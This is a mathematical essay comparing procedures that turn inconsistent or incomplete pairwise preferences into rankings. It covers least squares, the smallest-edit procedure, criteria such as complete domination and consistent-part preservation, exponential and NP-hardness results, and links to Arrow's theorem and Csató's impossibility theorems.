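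Both procedures satisfy identity for strict rankings. If the input is a ranking with ties, least squares returns that unchanged too. Each option's score is again its strict wins minus its strict losses, divided by n. Tied options beat and lose to the same rivals, so they get equal scores, and the score falls from each level of the ranking to the next. The smallest-edit procedure can't return a ranking with ties, because its answers are strict by definition.

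But identity covers very few cases. It doesn't apply, for example, to someone who compares ten options consistently but skips one comparison. A natural extension would require a procedure to keep every stated preference whenever they are all strict and contain no cycle. Csató and Rónyai (2015), in *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and weighting methods*, study almost exactly this requirement, which they call linear order preservation. Their version allows the procedure to turn a stated preference into a tie, but not to reverse it.

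The smallest-edit procedure meets even the stricter version. Without cycles there is nothing to delete, so every ranking it returns keeps every stated preference. Least squares fails both versions. Csató and Rónyai give an example with seven options and these 11 preferences:

- 1→2, 1→6, 1→7
- 2→3, 2→4
- 3→4, 3→5
- 4→5, 4→6
- 5→6, 5→7

Every arrow leads from a lower-numbered option to a higher-numbered one, so the preferences contain no cycle, and the ranking 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 keeps them all. But the least-squares scores for options 1 to 7 are 0.69, 0.73, 0.49, 0.02, −0.29, −0.86 and −0.80. Option 2 ranks above option 1, even though the person prefers 1 to 2 and doesn't prefer any option to 1.

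The reversal comes from reading x→y to mean that x scores exactly 1 more than y. The normal equations make each option's score an average over its comparisons, where a win contributes the loser's score plus 1 and a loss contributes the winner's score minus 1. Option 1 gets 1.73 from beating option 2, 0.14 from beating option 6 and 0.20 from beating option 7, for an average of 0.69. Options 6 and 7 score so low that beating them pulls option 1's average down. Option 2 has one loss, but it beat two options that score higher than 6 and 7, and its average is 0.73.

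Csató and Rónyai checked by computer that no example exists with six or fewer options, and that with seven options no example has fewer than 11 preferences. They also show that the reversal can be as large as one likes. In their construction, option 1 beats option 2, and a long series of groups with k members each lies between option 2 and the bottom. Option 1 beats only option 2 and the members of the last group. (They claim that for any k of at least 2, option 2's lead grows without limit as groups are added. Their own formula gives a limit of k² − 1, so the groups have to get larger as well, but the theorem stands.)

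A procedure can reverse a stated preference with fewer options if the person also states how strong each preference is. *The logarithmic least squares priorities and ordinal violations in the best-worst method* (Csató, 2023) examines a questionnaire that asks people to pick their best and worst options and compare all the others with those two. For each comparison, they say how many times better one option is than the other. The method then calculates a weight for each option by fitting the logarithms of these answers with least squares. In an example with six options, the person says that the best is twice as good as each of the other five, and that one of those five is nine times as good as the worst. The method gives that option a weight of 0.278 and the one the person called best a weight of 0.265.

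Csató proves that this cannot happen in such a questionnaire if every answer lies between p and p³ for some p greater than 1. On the logarithmic scale, this means the strongest preference is at most three times as strong as the weakest. In his example the smallest answer is 2, so the largest could be at most 8, but it is 9. Preferences of equal strength always meet the condition, so this simple questionnaire can't produce a reversal from them, which is why the reversal among seven options needed an intricate pattern of comparisons.

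Least squares can avoid such reversals if one first fills in the missing comparisons. *How to choose a completion method for pairwise comparison matrices* (2023) proves this for a method that fills them in by making the most inconsistent set of three options as consistent as possible, then the next most inconsistent, and so on. Least squares applied to the completed data then reverses none of the stated preferences, provided they contain no cycle. If they do contain a cycle, some reversal or tie is unavoidable.

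### Groups that win every comparison

When some preferences form cycles, a criterion has to specify which preferences the cycles don't affect. Suppose the diner considers a fifth meal, e, and prefers each of the other four to it. Her preferences among a, b, c and d are still inconsistent, but that is no reason to rank e anywhere but last.

niplav turns this into a criterion. One group of options completely dominates the rest if the person strictly prefers every member of the group to every option outside it. A procedure preserves complete domination if, in every ranking it returns, each member of the group is still strictly above every option outside it. No cycle can cross the boundary between the group and the rest, because no arrow leads back up, so a procedure never has to sacrifice any of these preferences to restore consistency.

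The smallest-edit procedure always preserves complete domination. Take any ranking that puts some outsider above some member of the top group. Lift the whole top group above the outsiders, without changing the order inside the group or the order among the outsiders. Preferences between two members of the group fare as they did before, and so do preferences between two outsiders. Among the preferences that cross the boundary, the old ranking reversed at least one and the new ranking reverses none. The new ranking therefore contradicts fewer stated preferences, so the old one was not among the nearest. (niplav's proof lifts one option at a time and reaches the same result.)

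The argument applies again inside each group. If the options fall into several levels, with every member of a level strictly preferred to everything below it, the levels stay in order and the procedure can resolve each one separately. With twenty options in five levels of four, for example, a computer needs to check only 24 orders per level, or 120 in total. The diner's original four meals have no such levels, since one cycle runs through all of them.

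After checking all graphs with up to five options and random samples of graphs with up to 13, niplav conjectured that least squares preserves complete domination.

The conjecture is true if the person has compared every pair. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) shows that the scores then amount to the Borda count, which for strict preferences ranks options by wins minus losses. Suppose the top group has p members and there are q outsiders, so n = p + q. Each member beats every outsider, so it has at least q wins and at most p − 1 losses, and its wins minus losses are at least q − p + 1. An outsider has at most q − 1 wins and at least p losses, so its wins minus losses are at most q − p − 1. These totals differ by at least 2, and the scores are the totals divided by n, so every member scores at least 2/n more than every outsider.

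Indifferences inside the groups don't weaken this bound. Each adds a second arrow between two options, which pulls their scores together. In the normal equations, the extra terms can only raise the lowest score in the top group and lower the highest score outside it.

With gaps, the conjecture is false. The following calculation gives a counterexample with ten options:

- T is a group of five options, each preferred to all three options in a group M;
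- each option in M is preferred to an option b;
- all nine of these options are preferred to an option z;
- the person has made no other comparisons.

That makes 15 + 3 + 9 = 27 strict preferences. The nine options other than z completely dominate it, so b should finish above z. By symmetry, all the options in T have the same score, and so do all those in M. Set the score of z to zero, which is harmless because only differences matter. The normal equations for an option in T, an option in M, and b are then:

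4s(T) − 3s(M) = 4

7s(M) − 5s(T) − s(b) = −3

4s(b) − 3s(M) = −2

The solution is s(T) = 1.45, s(M) = 0.60 and s(b) = −0.05. The remaining equation, for z, requires the scores of the nine other options to add up to 9, which they do, since 5 × 1.45 + 3 × 0.60 − 0.05 = 9. So b scores below z, even though z loses to every other option.

This happens because, under least squares, losing to a very good option lowers a score only slightly, and b was never compared with any of the options in T. Option b's three losses to the options in M contribute −0.40 each and its win over z contributes 1, so its average is −0.05. Option z loses nine times, but five of those losses are to options in T and contribute 0.45 each.

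The 27 preferences contain no cycle, so the person could have kept them all, and every ranking that the smallest-edit procedure returns does. The procedure violates the criterion even with four options in T instead of five. In that case b and z tie at zero, but the criterion requires b to be strictly above z.

niplav's random tests had little chance of finding such a case. The samples gave each possible arrow a probability of one half, so a given option is strictly preferred to another given option only a quarter of the time. With ten options, complete domination then almost always means a single option that beats, or loses to, all nine others, and this happens in about one graph in 13,000. If niplav drew 65,536 graphs of each size, as in the other least-squares samples, only about five of those with ten options could test the conjecture at all. With 13 options the expected number is about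 0.1.

A procedure could still satisfy complete domination by treating every missing comparison as a draw and ranking the options by wins minus losses. The earlier count of wins and losses still works because gaps can only occur inside the groups. But in the ten-option example, b has one win and three losses, while each option in M has two wins and five losses. The procedure therefore ranks b above all three options in M, reversing three stated preferences to keep one. It also treats missing comparisons as indifference. Filling the gaps by the method from *How to choose a completion method for pairwise comparison matrices* would avoid the reversals here, since the example has no cycle.

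### Parts that are already in order

Complete domination protects preferences between groups of options. We may also want to protect preferences within a group when they are consistent, even if the person's preferences as a whole are not. In niplav's example, an agent has consistent preferences among fruits and among dairy products, but not over food in general. It seems reasonable that the agent should still rank fruits the same way after the procedure.

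A consistent part is a set of options whose stated preferences form a strict ranking and which cannot be enlarged without losing that property. The diner's graph has three:

- {a, b, c}, which she ranks a, b, c;
- {b, c, d}, which she ranks b, c, d;
- {a, d}, in which she prefers d.

The pair {a, d} counts as a part in its own right because adding either b or c to it creates a cycle.

No ranking can keep the order of all three parts, because together they contain all six of her preferences, which are inconsistent. To preserve consistent parts, a procedure therefore only has to keep each part's order in at least one of the rankings it returns. Two rankings would be enough for the diner. The ranking d, a, b, c keeps the order of {a, b, c} and {a, d}, and the ranking b, c, d, a keeps the order of {b, c, d} and {a, d}.

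The smallest-edit procedure fails this test because it returns only the ranking a, b, c, d, which reverses d→a, so no answer preserves the part {a, d}. The procedure does better on the simple cycle a→b→c→a, where the parts are the three pairs and each pair keeps its order in two of the three rankings returned. niplav also constructs graphs in which the procedure loses a part of any chosen size.

Least squares also fails, because it reverses d→a. It ranks a and b equal, and c and d equal below them. niplav counts a part as kept even if the procedure ties some of the options in it, so the diner keeps {a, b, c} and {b, c, d}. If a part has to keep its strict order, she keeps none of the three. niplav mentions this stronger criterion but does not test it.

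To see how often parts survive, niplav computed a preservation rate for each graph. For every part, the rate takes the share of returned rankings that keep its order, and then averages these shares over all the parts. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* gives the following averages, which cover all graphs with up to five options and random samples of larger ones:

| Options | Smallest edit | Least squares |
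|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.5% | 100% |
| 4 | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 93.2% |
| 6 | 95.0% | 87.9% |
| 7 | 93.2% | 83.1% |
| 8 | not computed | 78.3% |
| 9 | not computed | 73.8% |
| 10 | not computed | 70.1% |

With four or more options, the smallest-edit procedure does better than least squares, and its lead grows with the number of options. niplav also counted the graphs in which every part survives in every returned ranking, a stricter test than the criterion requires. With seven options, 69.3 per cent of the graphs pass this test under smallest edit and 63.9 per cent under least squares. With ten options, 32.6 per cent pass under least squares. The published counts and percentages for smallest edit with three to five options don't match. At five options, 7.8 million of 33.6 million graphs is listed as 80.1 per cent, but it is 23 per cent. niplav conjectures that under smallest edit the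 average preservation rate falls to zero as the number of options grows.

These rates make both procedures look better than they would on most people's preferences. niplav's graphs include arrows from an option to itself, and half of all options have one. The published average numbers of parts, 1.125 with two options and 1.32 with three, can be reproduced only if such an option belongs to no part. Many graphs in the tables therefore have just one or two small parts, which are easy to keep. But the same convention can produce extreme failures. If the diner's graph had arrows from b to itself and from c to itself, {a, d} would be its only part, and the preservation rate under smallest edit would be zero.

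The picture changes for someone who has a strict preference between every two options. The 64 such graphs with four options are few enough to work through by hand:

| Preferences | Graphs | Smallest edit | Least squares, ties count as kept | Least squares, ties count as lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cycle | 24 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A cycle of three, with the other option above or below it | 16 | 67% | 100% | 0% |
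| The diner's pattern | 24 | 67% | 67% | 0% |
| Average | 64 | 79% | 88% | 38% |

On these graphs the smallest-edit procedure keeps 79 per cent, against 98.4 per cent over all graphs with four options. Which procedure keeps more depends on how ties are treated. Least squares declares the members of a cycle of three equal instead of breaking the cycle. This raises the same question as keeping every arrow by giving up strictness, namely whether a tie keeps the person's preferences or discards them.

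The smallest-edit procedure fails the criterion itself only on the diner's pattern, which occurs in 24 of the 64 graphs. In the 16 graphs with a separate cycle of three, each part keeps its order in two of the three rankings and loses it in the third.

Both procedures fail, but another can preserve every consistent part while also satisfying identity and complete domination. For each part, it builds a ranking level by level, using the levels that complete domination creates. Within each level, it lists the members of the part in their stated order and then the other options in any order. If no group dominates another, all the options form a single level. The ranking keeps the part in order and places every dominating group above the options it dominates. If the preferences already form a ranking, the only part is the whole set, and the procedure returns that ranking alone. For the diner,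 it could return a, b, c, d; b, c, d, a; and d, a, b, c. However, the person may receive as many rankings as she has consistent parts, and large graphs can have a great many.

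## Why does keeping every consistent part take so many rankings?

A procedure can keep every consistent part by returning one ranking for each. niplav proves that for some preferences, any procedure that keeps every consistent part must return a number of rankings that grows exponentially with the number of options.

### From one cycle to many

Even with three options, one ranking may not be enough. The cycle a→b→c→a has three parts, one for each preference, and a strict ranking can agree with at most two of them. Two rankings are enough, since the ranking a, b, c keeps a→b and b→c, and the ranking b, c, a keeps c→a.

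Suppose someone sorts restaurants into price classes, with three restaurants in each class. She prefers any restaurant in a more expensive class to any in a cheaper one, but within each class her preferences form a cycle. niplav's proof uses this pattern with n cycles, where every option in a higher cycle is preferred to every option in a lower one.

Each part of the stack contains exactly two options from every cycle. It can't contain all three, and if it contained fewer than two, it could take in another option from that cycle and still be consistent. There are three ways to choose two options from a cycle, so the stack has 3ⁿ parts. A ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in each cycle, so it keeps at most 2ⁿ parts. If k rankings together keep all the parts, k × 2ⁿ must be at least 3ⁿ, which means that k is at least 1.5ⁿ. (niplav's version assumes that the parts divide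 into separate groups of exactly 2ⁿ. They can't, because 3ⁿ is odd, but the count doesn't need that assumption.)

The person therefore needs at least 58 rankings with 30 options (ten cycles), and at least 3,326 with 60 options. Exponential growth eventually overtakes every polynomial, so a procedure that keeps every consistent part can't limit the number of its answers to a polynomial in the number of options.

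Having many parts doesn't by itself require many rankings. If the person had no preferences within a price class, each part would contain one restaurant from every class. Ten classes would again give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, parts, but a single ranking would keep them all because her preferences would contain no cycle.

With cycles, the list gets long because a ranking keeps a part only if it reverses none of the preferences within it. Each part contains 20 of the 30 restaurants. The 30 restaurants give 435 stated preferences, and the best rankings reverse only ten of them, one in each class. Such a ranking keeps about 98 per cent of her preferences but only 1,024 of the 59,049 parts, less than 2 per cent.

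### The exact number of rankings

The bound of 1.5ⁿ is usually too low, because different rankings keep some of the same parts. *The Inverse Football Pool Problem* (Brink, 2011) studies the same counting problem using football bets. A gambler predicts the results of n matches, each a win, a draw or a loss, and wants the fewest bets that guarantee at least one will be wrong about every match.

Each match stands for a cycle, and its three possible outcomes stand for the three preferences in that cycle. The outcomes predicted in a bet stand for the preferences that a ranking reverses, one in each cycle, and the actual results stand for the preferences that a part contains, one from each cycle. The ranking keeps the part exactly when the bet is wrong about every match. We can ignore rankings that reverse two preferences in a cycle, because another ranking always keeps the same parts and more.

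| Options | Parts | Bound from 1.5ⁿ | Fewest rankings that keep every part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 27 | 4 | 5 |
| 12 | 81 | 6 | 8 |
| 18 | 729 | 12 | 18 |
| 24 | 6,561 | 26 | 44 |
| 30 | 59,049 | 58 | 99 to 104 |
| 60 | about 3.5 billion | 3,326 | 5,742 to 9,152 |

Brink gives the values for up to 30 options, and the range for 60 follows from two inequalities in the same paper. The lower end holds because n cycles need at least 1.5 times as many rankings as n − 1 cycles. The rankings that keep any one preference in the top cycle must together keep every part of the other n − 1 cycles, so there are at least as many of them as n − 1 cycles need. Each ranking can keep at most two of the top cycle's three preferences, so adding up these rankings for all three counts each ranking at most twice, which gives the factor of 1.5.

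For v options, the bound of 1.5ⁿ is about 1.145ᵛ. niplav suspects that this bound can be improved. A stack of three-option cycles can't give a faster rate of growth, because about 1.1n × 1.5ⁿ rankings are always enough to keep every consistent part. A random draw of that many rankings, from those that reverse one preference per cycle, misses fewer than one part on average, so some selection of that size misses none.

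A different building block does slightly better. *Feedback Vertex Sets in Tournaments* (Gaspers and Mnich, 2009) describes seven options arranged in a circle, each preferred to the options one, two and four places further on. This graph has 21 parts of three options each. The three options that lose to any given option form a cycle. A ranking can therefore keep at most two of the three parts in which that option comes first, and it keeps two only if all three losers rank below that option.

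So the first four options in a ranking can each head at most two kept parts, the fifth at most one, and the last two none, which gives a total of at most nine. Nine is impossible because the fourth option would have to beat all of the last three, which would then form a cycle, while the fifth could head a part only if those three were in a consistent order. A ranking therefore keeps at most eight of the 21 parts, and a ranking that goes once round the circle keeps exactly eight. A stack of k such blocks needs at least (21/8)ᵏ rankings, or about 1.148ᵛ.

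Gaspers and Mnich also prove that v options have fewer than 1.674 to the power v parts if the person has strictly compared every pair. One ranking per part is always enough, so in this case the number of rankings needed in the worst case grows by a factor of between 1.148 and 1.674 per option.

### Why a complete list takes exponential time

Writing out each ranking takes at least one step. For the stack, a procedure that keeps every consistent part must write at least 1.5ⁿ rankings, so niplav concludes that no such procedure can run in polynomial time. This is a stronger barrier than the NP-hardness of the smallest-edit procedure, because the output would be too long to write in polynomial time even if NP-hard problems turned out to have polynomial-time algorithms.

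In Theorem 14, *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* correctly identifies polynomial time and keeping every consistent part as incompatible criteria. Its conclusion misstates this result by naming polynomial time and a polynomial number of answers instead. Those two are compatible, since least squares satisfies both if ties are allowed, as does a procedure that always returns the same ranking. In fact, any procedure that writes out its answers in polynomial time can return only polynomially many.

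The time bound applies only to procedures that list every ranking explicitly. For the stack, a procedure could instead give two orders for each cycle, (a, b, c) and (b, c, a), and accept any combination of them. With ten cycles, this describes 1,024 rankings of the 30 options, which together keep every consistent part. niplav observes that the parts have a similar product form, and suspects that some other graphs allow no compact description, but has not found such a graph.

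Whether such a graph exists depends on what counts as a description. A procedure could return the original preferences and a rule for building a ranking around any part the person names. The computer can check in polynomial time that the named options form a part, then put them in order and fit the other options around them. This works for every graph, but the person has to decide which part matters to her before she gets a ranking.

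She could also ask for the parts one at a time. If she has strictly compared every pair, an algorithm by Gaspers and Mnich can produce them with only a polynomial wait between one part and the next. She can stop whenever she likes, but she may then lose the parts she hasn't reached.

### Asking for less

The conflict disappears if a tie counts as keeping a preference, as it does when niplav tests least squares. Bossert and Suzumura turn the strict preferences on every cycle into ties, and filling the remaining gaps then gives a single ranking in polynomial time. This also satisfies identity and complete domination, because the strict preferences those criteria protect lie on no cycle. If a part must keep its strict order, allowing ties doesn't reduce the number of rankings needed, because breaking the ties in a ranking never loses a strict preference it had kept.

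A procedure could instead protect only the largest parts. For the diner these are {a, b, c} and {b, c, d}, and the single ranking a, b, c, d keeps them both, but it reverses her preference for d over a. For the stack this makes no difference, because all the parts have the same size, 2n options.

A procedure that had to keep only one largest consistent part could return a single ranking, but finding such a part is NP-hard. Spirkl and Xing (2026) give a short proof of this theorem, which is due to Speckenmeyer, in *Complexity of the Feedback Vertex Set Problem in Tournaments with Forbidden Subtournaments*. Their proof starts from vertex cover, a problem known to be hard, which takes a set of points joined by lines and asks for the fewest points that touch every line.

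1. For each point i, create two options, xᵢ and yᵢ, and start with the ranking x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on.
2. For each line between points i and j, with i before j, reverse the preference between xᵢ and xⱼ, so that xⱼ→xᵢ.
3. If a set of points touches every line, dropping their x options removes every reversed preference, and the rest form a consistent ranking.
4. Conversely, if dropping some options leaves a consistent ranking, the points they came from must touch every line. If they missed the line between i and j, then xᵢ, yᵢ and xⱼ would all remain and form the cycle xᵢ→yᵢ→xⱼ→xᵢ.

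The minimum number of options one must drop is therefore the size of the smallest vertex cover, so a fast way to find a largest consistent part would also solve the vertex cover problem quickly.

The problem is manageable when only a few options have to be dropped. *Focused Jump-and-Repair Constraint Handling for Fixed-Parameter Tractable Graph Problems* (2022) reports that the running time can be a polynomial in the number of options, multiplied by a factor that depends only on how many are dropped. This is possible because, when every pair has been compared, any inconsistency includes a cycle of three options, at least one of which must be dropped. A search that tries dropping each of the three in turn has at most 3ᵏ branches for k dropped options, or 243 for five.

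Finding one largest consistent part of the stack is easy. Spirkl and Xing show that if every pair is compared and no four options form the diner's pattern, the options fall into levels, each of which is either consistent or a cycle of three. Dropping any one option from each cycle leaves a largest consistent part. If the options differ in importance, dropping the least important one from each cycle keeps the part with the greatest total importance. So one largest part can be easy to find even when there are too many to keep them all.

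Keeping a single part is always easy if its size doesn't matter. A procedure can go through the options in any order and keep each one that forms a strict ranking with those already kept. But the resulting part depends on the order and may be small. Gaspers and Mnich describe a larger version of the diner's pattern that has only three parts. With 100 options, these parts contain 99, 98 and three options, and an unlucky order produces the part with three.

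Someone who only needs to choose one option could ignore the rest of the order and look at which options come first in at least one part. When every pair is compared, voting theorists call these options Banks winners. There can't be more winners than options, and the stack of 30 restaurants has only three, all in the most expensive class, even though it has 59,049 parts. But the winners alone don't determine what she should choose if the restaurants in that class are full.

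A procedure could also aim to keep most of each part's preferences instead of all. In the stack of 30 restaurants, each part contains 190 preferences, and a ranking that reverses one preference per class reverses at most ten of them. A single ranking then keeps about 95 per cent of every part's preferences. But in a lone cycle of three, each part has only one preference, so a single ranking still loses one part entirely.

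### Conjectures about the smallest-edit procedure

The impossibility results concern the worst graphs, while several of niplav's conjectures concern typical ones. One conjecture is that the share of graphs for which the smallest-edit procedure keeps every part in every returned ranking approaches zero as the number of options grows. This has a short proof. Suppose three options without arrows to themselves form a cycle of strict preferences. Each of those preferences belongs to some part, and every strict ranking reverses at least one of them, so every ranking loses a part. In a random graph, any given three options form such a cycle with probability 1/256. If the options are divided into separate groups of three, the chance that no group forms such a cycle approaches zero as the number of groups grows. The argument holds for every procedure that returns strict rankings.

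niplav also conjectures that there are graphs with any number of options above seven in which the smallest-edit procedure keeps no part at all. This is true as well. Take the diner's graph with arrows from b and c to themselves, whose only part is {a, d}, and add any number of options that have an arrow to themselves and no others. {a, d} is still the only part, and every nearest ranking still reverses it.

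The average number of nearest rankings is conjectured to grow without limit, and the average preservation rate to fall to zero, but neither conjecture has been proved. The preservation rate does fall to zero on the stack, where the smallest-edit procedure returns all 3ⁿ rankings that reverse one preference in each cycle. Each part survives in a fraction (2/3)ⁿ of these rankings, which is 1.7 per cent with 30 options. But random graphs rarely look like stacks, so this doesn't settle what happens on average.

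## Can two options be ranked without regard to the others?

Among the four meals, the diner prefers d to a, but the smallest-edit procedure ranks a above d because of her stated preferences involving b and c. If she had compared only a and d, the procedure would have kept her preference. Pairwise independence rules this out by requiring the final order of two options to depend only on the stated preference between them.

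The criterion is attractive because the diner could decide between a and d without listing every other meal, and changing her mind about b and c would never affect that choice. If a procedure returns several rankings, the stated preference between a and d must determine whether a ranks above d in all, some or none of them.

### Three options are enough for a conflict

With three or more options, no procedure can satisfy pairwise independence and identity and always return a ranking. The proof takes four steps.

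1. If someone states a→b, b→c and a→c, her preferences already form the ranking a, b, c, and identity keeps it. So a ends up above b, and b above c.
2. By pairwise independence, a must then end up above b whenever she states a→b, whatever else she states. Similarly, b must end up above c whenever she states b→c.
3. The preference c→a occurs in the ranking c, a, b, so by the same reasoning c must end up above a whenever she states c→a.
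4. If she states the cycle a→b→c→a, all three requirements apply at once, and no ranking can meet them.

Together, identity and pairwise independence force a procedure to return every strict preference exactly as stated, so it can't repair anything.

The conflict arises even without a cycle. Suppose she states a→b and b→c but doesn't compare a with c. The procedure must keep both preferences, so it ranks a above c. If she instead states c→b and b→a, it ranks c above a. She doesn't compare a with c in either case, so pairwise independence requires the same order for them in both, which rules out even filling a gap by transitivity.

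Giving up identity instead leaves only procedures that ignore most of what the person states. Suppose a procedure satisfies pairwise independence and always returns one strict ranking. Suppose also that the final order of a and b depends on what she states about them, and likewise for b and c. Some statements then put a above b above c, and others put c above b above a. The order of a and c must differ between these cases even if her statement about a and c is the same in both, which violates pairwise independence. So two pairs whose order depends on her statements can never share an option. With ten options, there can be at most five such pairs out of 45, and the procedure fixes the order of at least 40 in advance. Any useful procedure therefore has to give up pairwise independence.

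### Arrow's theorem and the divided chooser

Social choice theorists know a similar conflict from a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about combining several people's rankings into one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions:

- the rule handles every combination of individual rankings;
- it always produces a ranking, possibly with ties;
- if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y;
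- no single person's strict preferences always prevail;
- the group's order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y.

No rule for a finite group meets all five conditions if there are at least three alternatives. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) restates this theorem for directed graphs, where each voter supplies a complete and transitive graph and the rule must produce another such graph. Any rule that meets the four conditions other than non-dictatorship makes one voter a dictator.

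The last condition resembles pairwise independence, but Arrow's theorem is harder to prove than the result about cycles. Identity settles the order of every pair on which the person has a strict preference, whereas Arrow's unanimity condition settles only the pairs on which everyone agrees, so proving the theorem also requires showing that one voter decides the rest. Unlike the person in the result about cycles, each of Arrow's voters has consistent preferences. With a single such voter, returning her ranking unchanged satisfies every condition except the ban on dictators, which has no purpose in a group of one.

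Arrow's theorem can still apply to one person if her considerations, such as taste and price, take the place of voters. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that we can expect people who judge by many criteria to have circular preferences, and pointed to experiments in which they did. Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, describes the common assumption that the theory of individual choice is much less problematic than the theory of group choice. That assumption is harder to defend if a person's considerations can rank options differently, as voters do.

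Researchers disagree about how often people really have circular preferences. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) reconsidered the data from a 1969 experiment by Tversky and from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They concluded that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences was lacking. If they are right, cycles may rarely arise in practice, but the impossibility proof only requires that they be possible.

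Dictatorship is less objectionable inside one person than in a group. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) explains a person's preferences as the product of many patterns of social approval and disapproval. There, non-dictatorship means that no single pattern determines the person's choice in every situation. This is plausible as a description, because many people draw on several identities, but fairness doesn't require it. If the diner always chooses according to her allergies and uses taste only to break ties, her health is a dictator in Arrow's sense, but this doesn't wrong anyone.

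Arrow's rules use only rankings because he saw no sense in adding one individual's utility to another's, but one person may be able to compare the strengths of her own considerations. If the diner can say how much more she would pay for a tastier meal, she can score each meal on taste and price and add the scores. The totals always form a ranking, and the order of any two meals depends only on their own scores. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply here because the scores contain more information than rankings do. This method doesn't help a person who can't say how her considerations trade off, or a procedure that receives only the arrows.

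In 1952 the economist Ian Little argued that if people's tastes change, we should expect a new social order that needn't be related in any particular way to the old one. If Little is right, procedures needn't satisfy pairwise independence, because it links the results for different graphs. His objection doesn't apply to identity, which concerns each graph by itself. But a procedure that may treat every graph in an unrelated way is hard to justify to the person who uses it, so a weaker link between its results still seems worth having.

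*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out that Arrow also assumes menu independence, meaning that choices from every set of available options follow one ranking of all the alternatives. Weakening this assumption is another possible way to avoid the conflict. A person with the cycle a→b→c→a could follow her stated preference whenever only two options are available, and use some other rule when she has all three. She would keep every stated preference, but her choices would not follow a single ranking. If she chose b from all three, for example, she would switch to a once c sold out, because she prefers a to b.

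### Ignoring only remote comparisons

A weaker criterion lets the order of a and b depend on how each compares with other options, but not on how those other options compare with each other. Csató studies this criterion in *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* (2018) as "independence of irrelevant matches", a name that comes from ranking sports teams. The criterion has no effect with fewer than four options, because a comparison that involves neither a nor b needs two other options.

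The row-sum method scores each option by its wins minus its losses, counting a tie as zero, and ranks the options by score. It satisfies this criterion because a comparison between c and d can't change the score of a or b.

The smallest-edit procedure fails even if the person has compared every pair. It ranks the diner's meals a, b, c, d. Suppose she reverses her preference for c over d. Then c loses to the other three meals, which form the cycle a→b→d→a, and the procedure returns three rankings, each with c at the bottom. One of them, b, d, a, c, puts b above a, so her change of mind about c and d has left the order of a and b unsettled.

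The row-sum method takes no account of how strong an option's rivals are. Self-consistency, a criterion that Chebotarev and Shamis introduced in 1997, requires a procedure to do so. Take two options x and y with the same number of comparisons, and pair off the rivals of x with the rivals of y. If x did at least as well against each of its rivals as y did against the matching one, and each of x's rivals ranks at least as high as the matching one, then x must rank at least as high as y. If any of those results or rivals is strictly better, x must rank strictly higher. The strength of a rival is its place in the procedure's own answer, hence the name. (Where a person has compared a pair several times, the condition applies to the answers after splitting them into rounds.)

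Csató proves that no procedure that ranks options by scores can satisfy both criteria. His example has four options in a ring. The person compares 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4, and 4 with 1, but not 1 with 3 or 2 with 4. She is indifferent in three of these comparisons and prefers 4 to 3. Self-consistency then forces 1 above 2:

1. Options 1 and 3 have the same rivals, 2 and 4. Both tie with 2, but 1 ties with 4 while 3 loses to it. So 1 ranks above 3.
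2. Options 4 and 2 have the same rivals, 1 and 3. Both tie with 1, but 4 beats 3 while 2 only ties with it. So 4 ranks above 2.
3. Suppose 2 ranked at least as high as 1. The order would then run from 4 down through 2 and 1 to 3, with 2 and 1 possibly level.
4. Option 1 ties with 2 and 4, and option 2 ties with 1 and 3. Under the supposition, 2 is at least as strong as 1, and 4 is stronger than 3. Option 1 therefore has the same results against stronger rivals and must rank above 2, which contradicts the supposition.

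Now suppose she prefers 3 to 4 and everything else stays the same. The ring is the same as before, except that 1 has changed places with 2, and 3 with 4. By the same argument, 2 must rank above 1. But the comparison she reversed involves neither 1 nor 2, so independence of irrelevant matches requires their order to stay the same.

The result makes sense given the person's preferences. She finds 1 as good as 4 and 2 as good as 3. If she prefers 4 to 3, that is indirect evidence for ranking 1 above 2, and the reverse preference is evidence for ranking 2 above 1. A procedure that satisfies independence of irrelevant matches cannot use this evidence.

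The conflict arises even without indifference if we also require neutrality, meaning that the options' names make no difference. Suppose she states the strict preferences 1→2→3→4→1 and leaves the other two pairs uncompared. Moving every name one place around the cycle leaves these preferences unchanged, so the procedure must rank all four options equal. If she reverses 3→4, the cycle disappears, and self-consistency requires 1 to rank above 2 by nearly the same argument. A comparison between 3 and 4 has again changed the order of 1 and 2.

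Independence of irrelevant matches also conflicts with keeping stated preferences where possible. Suppose someone is indifferent between 1 and 3 and between 2 and 4, prefers 3 to 4, and compares nothing else. The only ranking that keeps all three judgements puts 1 and 3 level, above 2 and 4. If she prefers 4 to 3 instead, 2 and 4 must rank above 1 and 3, so the order of 1 and 2 depends on a comparison that involves neither. The conflict arises without any assumption about the strength of rivals, and it suggests giving up independence of irrelevant matches when a person has not compared every pair. Csató also finds self-consistency harder to dispute, and cites an earlier judgement that when options face different rivals, the independence criterion is "a property one would rather not have".

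Self-consistency has its own weakness, because a ranking can serve as evidence for itself. Csató gives an example with six options in a ring, where all neighbours tie except that 1 beats 6 and 3 beats 4. The natural ranking puts 1, 2 and 3 level, above 4, 5 and 6. But self-consistency also allows a ranking with 5 first, then 4 and 6 level, then 1 and 3 level, and 2 last. This puts both losers above both winners. The criterion allows it because the losers' rivals are ranked so high that it can't compare the losers with the winners.

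### Ways round the conflict

The conflict disappears if the person has compared every pair equally often, as the diner with six stated preferences has. Least squares then ranks options by wins minus losses, so it agrees with the row-sum method and satisfies both criteria. Comparing each option the same number of times isn't enough, since each option in Csató's ring of four has two comparisons and the conflict remains.

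With gaps, one can weaken the independence criterion. A macrovertex is a group of options that the person has compared equally often with each option outside the group. Suppose she compares each of three soups with each of five main courses. The soups form a macrovertex, and two weaker criteria apply:

- macrovertex independence, by which comparisons among the soups don't affect the order of the main courses;
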